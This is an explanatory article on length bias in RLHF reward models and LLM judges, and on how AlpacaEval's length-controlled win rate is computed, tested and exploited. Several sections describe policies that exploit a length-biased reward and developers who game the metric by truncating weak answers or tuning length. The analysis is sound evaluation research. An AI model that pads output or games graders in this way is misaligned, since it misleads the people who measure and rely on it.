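# Separating length from quality in reward models and automatic win rates

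## How length enters a learned reward, and what it means to remove it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training stage that helps turn a raw text predictor into an assistant people like to use. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that scores new responses roughly as the raters would, and then train the language model to score well. Assistants trained this way tend to write longer answers. Some of the extra text helps the reader, but some is there only because the reward model scores longer responses higher. Length bias is the part of the score's dependence on length that response quality does not justify.

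The effect is still large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a training run with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The run doubled the average answer length of the open model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). Deciding how much of such an increase to remove requires some knowledge of how the score is produced.

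### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. A language model that can already follow instructions produces two responses to a prompt $x$. A rater marks one as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$; together they form a preference pair. The reward model $r(x,y)$ usually starts as a language model too. An added linear layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

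The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Since only differences enter, adding the same amount to every response to a given prompt changes nothing. The data therefore fix how responses to one prompt compare with each other, but not how a response to one prompt compares with a response to another. This becomes important when someone wants to measure length bias.

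A reward model can learn to reward length even if raters don't care about it. Suppose a model's only input is length, so that $r = w \times$ (length in hundreds of tokens), and the two responses in every pair differ by exactly 100 tokens. If raters chose the longer one 60% of the time, the loss is smallest where $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, which gives $w = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Every extra 100 tokens then adds 0.41 to the reward, whatever they contain. Raters may have chosen the longer responses because those more often included a step the user needed, but the loss depends only on which response they chose, not on why they chose it.

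If the same model also has a good detector of quality, and quality explains all the choices, the best-fitting $w$ drops to zero. So length accounts for whatever the model can't explain with better features. Length is also much easier to detect than correctness, which is why real reward models still rely on it even though they have plenty of capacity for other features.

### From a score to a policy

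The language model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, then learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The objective has an exact solution:

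$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In the toy case, take $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses that differ by 100 tokens. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the longer one by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58, which turns a 60–40 lean in the data into something close to a rule. The multiplier depends on the size of the reward gap as well as on the ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can still produce different policies.

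Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. With the length-only reward above, it keeps the longest response. The shift from the starting model has a known size, $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 3.2 for N = 64.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a weakness that both routes share. The paper used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so it peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)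 still takes this rise and fall as its starting point. Writing longer responses is one of the easiest ways for a policy to pass the peak.

### Judges and win rates

Human evaluation is slow, so developers often have a strong language model compare two responses. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this judge prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Some papers report a variant, such as the win score $50 + 100 \times (n_{\mathrm{win}} - n_{\mathrm{lose}})/n$ in *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward model with a separate length component. A score of 50 means equal wins and losses.

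Judges have length bias as well. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites findings that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favor the longer of two answers of comparable quality. This makes a reward model harder to check, because a judge with this bias will favor a policy that has learned to pad its answers. The bias can also enter training, since a reward learned from AI judges' preference labels takes on the judges' biases (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Lambert recounts that length bias became so common that the automatic leaderboards AlpacaEval and WildBench added corrections for it.

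### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues published the best-known measurement of the problem in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form answers with human labels), Stack (technical answers with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels).

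Their key statistic is how much the average reward improved within each 20-token bucket of response length. The rest of the gain came from responses moving to longer buckets. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length, $1 - |\mathrm{len}/L - 1|$, which peaks at a target length $L$ fixed for each dataset. As a further control, they sampled eight responses from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. All win rates below are against the starting model.

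| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen response is the longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

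On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses, and only 2% came from higher reward at similar lengths. The 2% figure is somewhat fragile because responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length buckets allowed a real comparison. With a stronger KL penalty and more overlap, the share was 15%, which is still low. Stack appears less dependent on length, partly because its responses started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

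The judge was a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The longest-of-eight control suggests that a bias toward long answers in this panel doesn't fully explain the length-only result. On WebGPT, the control's responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The control doesn't help on Stack, where all the variants score about the same. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy on WebGPT grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive filler, so the policy can only get longer by becoming more descriptive. If they are right, the experiment shows that these learned rewards added very little beyond length, and also that pressure toward length can improve content.

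The sample answers show PPO both correcting an answer and adding length. When asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the WebGPT model picked paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly picked iron and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph about every other option. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO and a long paragraph covering safety, medical conditions and personal choice afterward.

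The imbalance in the data does not predict how much a reward model relies on length. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, 0.72. It was also the least accurate, agreeing with held-out labels only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs, the reward models stayed near zero confidence on most of them, and the confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. This fits the toy case, in which the model relies on length when it fails to learn anything better. It also suggests that balancing the lengths in the data may not be enough. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on RLCD, the correlation stayed high.

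Length bias can also favor shorter answers. The same team trained a reward model on harmlessness preferences, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. PPO against this model did not lengthen responses.

### Why length cannot simply be deleted

Length carries some information about quality, which a reward that ignored length altogether would lose. A proof needs its steps, and a user who asks for a detailed comparison has asked for a long answer. Lambert attributes the longer responses that RLHF produces to average users often preferring fuller ones, though not every user does. His example of added length being worthwhile is Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose responses grew longer in training while it climbed ten places in Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

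*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges in its limitations that the true correlation between human preference and length may well not be zero. Work on judges has split the win rate into a part independent of length and a part that reflects the amount of information in a response. Removing all influence of length would also remove some of the second part.

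### Three different goals

Papers on length control tend to speak of removing length bias as if that were a single target. There are at least three.

Two responses that convey the same thing should get the same score, however many words they use. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of this standard. It aims to remove length-driven differences in reward when correctness is held fixed, and explicitly does not aim for "global length neutrality".

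Zero correlation between reward and length is a statistical property of a set of responses, defined without reference to their content. *ODIN* optimizes for it directly by adding the absolute correlation between the quality score and length to the training loss.

If the goal is the right length for each prompt, the reward should peak at that length. Both excessive brevity and padding should lower the reward, even when the padding contains no errors.

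An invented example separates length from quality. One prompt asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and another asks for an explanation of how a bill becomes law. Each prompt has a 10-token response and a 210-token response.

| Response | Tokens | Score under equal content | Score under right length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, bare answer | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Year, same answer padded | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Bill, one-line stub | 10 | 0 | 0 |
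| Bill, full explanation | 210 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with length | | 0.58 | 0 |

The equal-content scorer works as it should, yet its scores correlate with length at 0.58 because the full explanation is better than the stub. Bringing that correlation to zero would require lowering the explanation's score, raising the stub's or lowering the padded answer's. The right-length scorer has zero correlation but violates equal content, since it scores the bare year above the padded answer. Its zero correlation also depends on the mix of prompts. With three explanatory prompts for every factual one, the correlation would be 0.5.

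Real reward models show the same conflict. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models grade-school math problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). An older model identified the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the bias toward verbosity, did so less often, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Yet for one of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reward and length had a positive correlation of 0.27 on a broad benchmark. This model therefore favors long answers if the standard is zero correlation between reward and length, but penalizes them if the standard is equal treatment of correct answers.

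Even "zero correlation" between reward and length is ambiguous, because the correlation can be measured in two ways. The pooled correlation takes responses to many prompts together, while the within-prompt correlation compares responses to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal policy, so the within-prompt correlation is closer to what optimization exploits. Lamparth and colleagues applied one published correction to five reward models, and the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, four of the five models ended up with negative correlations, so selecting answers with them tended to favor shorter ones.

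## How a length-controlled win rate is computed

A leaderboard needs only one number per model, so it can correct for length after the judge has finished. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, does this. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline (a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo) each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage.

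*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what this win rate would be if the evaluated model's responses were as long as the baseline's. Those responses are not observed, so the estimate, called the length-controlled (LC) win rate, relies on a statistical model of how the judge's preferences vary with length. Papers such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), on a variant of direct preference optimization, still report it alongside the raw win rate.

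### Length as a mediator

The choice of model affects the judge's verdict partly through length, because some models write more and the judge tends to prefer longer responses. It also affects the verdict through everything else about the responses, such as correctness and relevance. In causal inference, length is called a mediator here, because the choice of model changes it and it in turn changes the verdict. The effect that passes through length is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and try to keep only the direct effect.

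LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which makes a similar adjustment to the human votes on Arena, calls length a confounder rather than a mediator. A confounder is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, as age is for Alzheimer's disease and mortality. Length isn't a confounder here, because it doesn't determine which model answered. The distinction matters because adjusting for a confounder improves the estimate of the whole effect, while adjusting for a mediator removes a real part of it, and someone has to decide that this part shouldn't count.

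The statistical name for what remains is the controlled direct effect. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0m}]$$

where $Y_{1m}$ is the outcome with the exposure and $Y_{0m}$ the outcome without it, both with the mediator at level $m$. One of their examples is a campaign against childhood burns, which works partly by getting parents to turn down their water heaters. If a new ordinance caps heaters at 120°F anyway, the city will want to know what the campaign still achieves at that temperature.

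For AlpacaEval, the exposure is replacing the baseline's answer with the evaluated model's, and the mediator is the difference in length between the two answers, which is held at zero. The baseline scores 50% against itself, so the controlled direct effect is the LC win rate minus 50 percentage points.

### The three terms

The regression predicts the judge's preference $q$ from three terms that add up to a log-odds:

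$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The evaluated model is now $m$, the baseline is $b$ and the instruction is $x$. The two responses have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

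The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction. Using this term alone would give a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model.

The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation without first subtracting the mean, so zero still means equal length. The tanh function then maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. A response that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.76, two gets 0.96, and three gets 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because extra length should have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how far length moves the log-odds, and each evaluated model has its own.

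Other leaderboards build the length feature differently. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths before normalizing it. A 20-token difference then becomes 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520. Arena-Hard-v2, another automatic benchmark, also includes a length feature in its Bradley–Terry fit. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this fit to compare policies trained with different length controls.

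In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how strongly the evaluated model's results follow that difficulty. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. The choice of model doesn't cause an instruction's difficulty, so there is no indirect effect to remove. The term still helps by explaining variation that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise.

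### Fitting the regression

When the baseline is fixed, its own parameters can be omitted because they only shift the other parameters. A leaderboard of $M$ models and $N$ instructions then has $3M + N$ parameters, with three for each model and one difficulty for each instruction. For 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 1,189 parameters to estimate from 103,040 comparisons.

The regression is fitted in two stages. The first stage estimates the 805 instruction difficulties from all the models jointly, because each model has only one comparison per instruction, which can't show whether the instruction or the response was unusual. This stage sets $\psi_m - \psi_b$ to 1 for every model to fix the scale, since doubling every $\gamma$ and halving every $\psi$ would give identical predictions. The second stage keeps these difficulties and fits $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately,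 so it estimates three numbers per model from 805 comparisons.

The second stage is separate for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change any published score. Re-estimating the difficulties each time would make them more accurate, but it would also keep changing the leaderboard, and Dubois and colleagues didn't think the added accuracy was worth that.

The fit minimizes cross-entropy, the same kind of loss used to train reward models. It uses an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the coefficients, and five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth. Both are standard precautions against overfitting when there are few models or instructions.

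The length coefficient $\phi$ has a weak penalty to keep developers from gaming the metric. A developer could cut responses to a few characters wherever the model does badly and leave its best ones intact. Short responses would then lose and longer ones would win, so without the penalty, the fit would produce a large $\phi$ and a high predicted win rate at equal length. With the penalty, poor results lower the model term first, and length explains only what is left. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty made no noticeable difference for models whose responses hadn't been manipulated.

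### Setting the length difference to zero

At equal length the tanh term is zero, so it disappears from the formula:

$$\text{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

The calculation makes one prediction per instruction and averages the predictions. This follows the general method for computing a controlled direct effect, which *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* calls regression standardization. The method predicts the outcome at the chosen level of the mediator for each value of the background variables (here, the instruction), then averages over those values.

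Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.6, and ignore the instruction term. When its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are

$$-0.4 + 0.6 \times \tanh(1) = -0.4 + 0.457 = 0.057$$

which gives a predicted preference of 51.4%. Without the length term the log-odds are −0.4 and the preference is 40.1%. If this comparison is typical, the model has a raw win rate of about 51%, slightly ahead of the baseline, and an LC win rate of about 40%. The same coefficients give these predictions at other lengths:

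| Length difference (standard deviations) | tanh | Log-odds | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.86 | 29.8% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 46.9% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 54.9% |

The first extra standard deviation is worth 11 points, and the next two together are worth less than 4.

Adding the instruction term back changes the result slightly because the averaging comes after the logistic function. If half the instructions add 1 to the log-odds and the other half subtract 1, the predictions at equal length are 64.6% and 19.8%. Their average is 42.2%, about two percentage points higher than without the term.

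For a model that writes less than the baseline, the correction usually raises the score. On the March 2024 leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters against the baseline's 2,049, and its win rate rose from 29.0% raw to 40.4% length-controlled. An open model from Snorkel with best-of-16 selection averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which put it below Claude 3 Opus.

Length control adjusts only the average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a paper on the consistency of automatic judges, points out that it changes no individual verdict. A padded response that beat a better short one is still recorded as a win, and the LC win rate doesn't identify which of the 805 verdicts were wrong.

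### Why the result is still a win rate

A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, as it should. The model and instruction terms are differences between identical parameters and the two lengths are the same, so all three terms are zero, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

Swapping the two models should give the complement of the original win rate. The swap reverses the signs of the model term, the instruction term and the length difference. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the length term changes sign too, and so does the whole log-odds. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the new prediction is 1 minus the old one, and averaging over instructions preserves this. In the example, the baseline's log-odds against the model at equal length are 0.4, which gives 59.9%, the complement of the model's 40.1%.

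Any extra term keeps both properties if it is zero for identical responses and changes sign when the two responses are swapped. The same method could control for other differences between responses, such as the number of lists.

The fitted parameters also predict win rates between models that the judge never compared. Suppose a second model has a model term of −1.0, which gives it an LC win rate of 26.9% against the baseline. The first model's log-odds against it are −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6, so the first model should win 64.6% of the time. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the assumption that the models' strengths lie on a common scale, apart from the adjustment for instruction difficulty.

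### Two simpler corrections

AlpacaEval users had already proposed simpler fixes, and Dubois and colleagues tested two kinds against the regression.

The length-balanced win rate is the average of a model's win rate on instructions where its response is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on instructions where its response is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer response on 700 instructions and wins 50% of them, and writes the shorter one on 105 and wins 20% of those. Its raw win rate is 46.1%, and its length-balanced win rate is 35%. The 105 shorter responses carry half the weight, which makes the estimate noisier.

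It also makes cheating easy. A developer could keep 20 strong, long responses and cut the other 785 to a few characters each. If the model wins 80% of the 20 and loses the rest, its raw win rate is 2%, but its length-balanced win rate is 40%.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by some function of the lengths. The best version Dubois and colleagues tried divided by a logistic function of the average length difference, with an adjustable steepness. This is easy to compute, but the result is no longer a win rate. Suppose two models tie at 50%, and the divisor is 1.2 for the more verbose model and 0.8 for the other. Their scores become 41.7 and 62.5, which add up to more than 100. With the same 0.8 divisor, a terse model with a raw win rate of 90% would score 112.5.

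The table gives the paper's comparison. The first row is the rank correlation with Arena. Gameability is the relative spread between a model's scores when it is told to be concise, told to be verbose, and given neither instruction. The last row is how far each metric exceeds the raw win rate on GPT-4 responses truncated to exploit the correction.

| Measure | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-balanced | Length-normalized |
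|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gameability | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Gain from truncation (points) | 0.0 | 8.5 | 40.8 | 3.6 |

The regression beats length balancing on all three measures. Its lead over normalization is less clear, because normalization resists truncation better and the 0.02 gap in correlation is small for a comparison over 38 models. Dubois and colleagues also preferred the regression because it estimates a defined causal quantity and its result can still be read as a win rate.

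### What the counterfactual assumes

According to Schuler and colleagues, estimating a controlled direct effect requires that no unmeasured variable affects both the exposure and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. It also requires positivity, meaning that every level of the mediator has some chance of occurring under each exposure.

Every model in AlpacaEval answers the same instructions, which mostly prevents confounding of the exposure, the choice of model. Length is harder to handle because even randomly assigning models to instructions wouldn't randomize response length, so anything that makes a response both longer and better will distort the estimate. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation on a reasoning question.

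A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the judge has no length bias, and a model includes worked steps on 80% of instructions. It wins 70% of those and 40% of the rest, so its raw win rate is 64%. Responses with steps are longer than the baseline's by a fixed amount, and those without are shorter by the same amount. A regression without regularization fits both groups exactly, and its prediction at equal length is halfway between their log-odds, which gives an LC win rate of 55.5%. The correction has removed 8.5 points that the model gained by explaining its answers.

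The instruction term gives only partial protection because it captures a pattern of difficulty estimated across all models and does not account for topics on which one model writes both more and better. Adding a feature for worked steps may not solve this, because the choice of model influences whether the steps appear. Schuler and colleagues warn that adjusting for such a variable with ordinary regression biases the estimate of the direct effect.

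Experiments that change the length may not isolate its effect either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs built to differ in quality, then reversed which output in each pair was longer and asked returning annotators to judge again. The win rate of the excellent outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the reversal flips the sign of length's contribution $L$ and leaves the remaining advantage $Q$ unchanged, then in points above 50%, $Q + L = 20.3$ and $Q - L = -6.3$. This makes $L$ 13.3 points, $Q$ 7.0 points, and the length-balanced win rate 57%. But *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate length bias from substantive quality, presumably because an excellent output also loses content when it gets shorter.

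*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, has a language model make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The model then rewrites that rewrite, and the method compares the two rewritten versions so that both have been through the rewriter. Single rewrites gave different estimates of length's effect, so the estimate also depends on how the length is changed.

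Positivity fails when a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and that without positivity nobody can accurately estimate how the model would do at equal length. Suppose the responses are 600 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A typical standardized difference is then 6, so tanh is almost exactly 1 throughout and the length term is effectively the constant $\phi$. If the raw win rate is 60%, the data determine only the sum of the model term and $\phi$, which is about 0.41. A model term of 0.41 with $\phi = 0$ fits the verdicts as well as a model term of −0.4 with $\phi = 0.81$, but the first gives an LC win rate of 60% and the second gives 40%. The extra penalty on $\phi$ favors the first, so a model that pads every response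 by a similar amount could largely escape the correction.

As one remedy, the paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers so that the lengths overlap. LMSYS's regression is less exposed to the problem because it fits a single length coefficient for all models, so it can estimate the effect of length from the other models. This requires assuming that length has the same effect for every model.

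Because AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient, the ranking can depend on the choice of zero as the length difference. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes more generally that when exposure and mediator interact, the controlled direct effect differs from one mediator level to another. In an example with two models, the earlier model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.6, and the other has −0.5 and 1.0. When both match the baseline's length, the earlier model has the higher win rate, 40.1% to 37.8%. When both write one standard deviation more than the baseline, it trails, 51.4% to 56.5%. Dubois and colleagues list wanting to compare models at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

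The regression also makes the same length adjustment for two 50-word responses as for two 500-word responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead compares responses of similar length. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five 200-word bands, up to 1,000 words, and the judge compared each response with the reference in its band. GPT-4 also wrote the responses, under three prompts: one for brevity, one for detail, and a "quality enhancement" prompt for answers that are detailed, relevant and logical.

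| Prompt | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Win rate against length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

The regression and the matched comparison nearly agree on the detailed prompt but differ by 7 to 8 points on the other two. Some of the gap may come from the references, since Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length can change its quality. The two methods also measure different things, because the matched comparison adjusts the reference to the length of the evaluated model's answer, while the LC win rate is a prediction for that model writing at the baseline's length.

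## How well length-controlled win rates hold up

If the length correction works, telling a model to write more or less should barely change its score. To test this, Dubois and colleagues ran each of six models with a prompt to be concise, a prompt to be detailed, and no instruction about length. Each table cell gives the lowest and highest of the three win rates. The raw win rate was always lowest with the concise prompt and highest with the detailed one.

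| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

On the raw metric, Claude 2.1 with the detailed prompt beats GPT-4 Turbo with the concise one, which makes no sense as a comparison of the two models. Length control fixes this. It shrinks the range of scores across prompts from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, and nearly eliminates it for Mixtral. The other four models improve much less. Claude 2.1's range falls only from 15 points to 12, and Alpaca 7B's is no smaller than before, even as a share of its higher score.

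Some of the remaining change in win rate may be legitimate. Concise answers can leave out something the user needed, and the model's win rate should then fall even after controlling for length. The test has no separate measure of quality, so it can't distinguish a real drop in quality from leftover length bias.

### Exploiting the correction

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own metric by truncating GPT-4's weaker answers, which the penalty on the length coefficient is meant to prevent. The raw win rate after truncation was 3.7%. The regression raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty therefore removes more than half of the gain, but the length-controlled win rate is still more than three times the raw one. Truncation isn't a good way to climb the leaderboard, though, because the three older GPT-4 versions listed there had length-controlled win rates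 of 30% to 38% with their answers intact.

Choosing a favorable length is more practical. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) did this with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to obey word limits in the prompt. The paper first set each instruction's limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, then scaled all the limits up or down together. The length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%, although the model's weights and the underlying questions stayed the same. At the best setting, this 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

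Six points is large compared with the gain from ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the same paper, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 3.4 points, from 22.9% to 26.3%. Part of the six-point range may be noise, since a raw win rate near 26% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, and taking the highest and lowest of several settings exaggerates the spread. But a developer who tries several lengths and reports the best one would benefit from the noise too.

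Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4 Turbo itself. They took reference answers it had written in five length bands and scored them against its ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
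| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Over the first four bands, the correction reduces a 50-point range in win rate to about 10 points. In the longest band, the length-controlled win rate drops by 18 points while the raw win rate drops by only 4. In log-odds, ignoring the instruction term, the regression's length effect is about 0.73 in the 600–800 band and 1.27 in the longest, a large increase for 200 extra words in a formula with diminishing returns. The likely cause is that hardly any of the longest answers were as short as the baseline's, so the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues also suggest that very long answers lose consistency, which would explain the small drop in the raw win rate but not the size of the drop after correction.

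Outputs with no useful content have also obtained high length-controlled win rates.

### What agreement with Arena shows

A metric could be stable under all these manipulations and still be wrong, so agreement with Arena's ranking matters too. The rise in Spearman (rank) correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models means the typical (root-mean-square) disagreement fell from 3.8 places to 2.2, assuming no ties.

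A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement is probably real, but 38 models are too few to be sure. Both correlations are also high partly because the models are easy to rank. Raw win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard ranged from about 2% to 50%, and almost any sensible metric would rank the models at the top above those at the bottom. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the metric can order two models of similar strength.

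The changes in rank fit the idea that some developers had been exploiting length. Proprietary models, which often wrote less, generally rose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged only 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF.

But Arena's voters may favor length too. Suppose that 100 extra words add 1 unit to an answer's score with human voters and 3 units with the GPT-4 judge, and that both weight everything else equally. The raw metric then overstates the value of those words to the voters by 2 units. Removing length entirely understates it by only 1 unit, so agreement with the voters improves even though they do value length. The rise in correlation is therefore good evidence that the judge gave length more weight than Arena's voters did, but poor evidence that the right weight is zero.

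Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because human annotators showed similar biases on the data its developers analyzed. They added a correction once the leaderboard became a target and models began to exploit the judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Models could come to exploit the corrected metric too. Its 0.98 correlation with Arena comes from models whose developers had not yet had a chance to optimize for the corrected metric.

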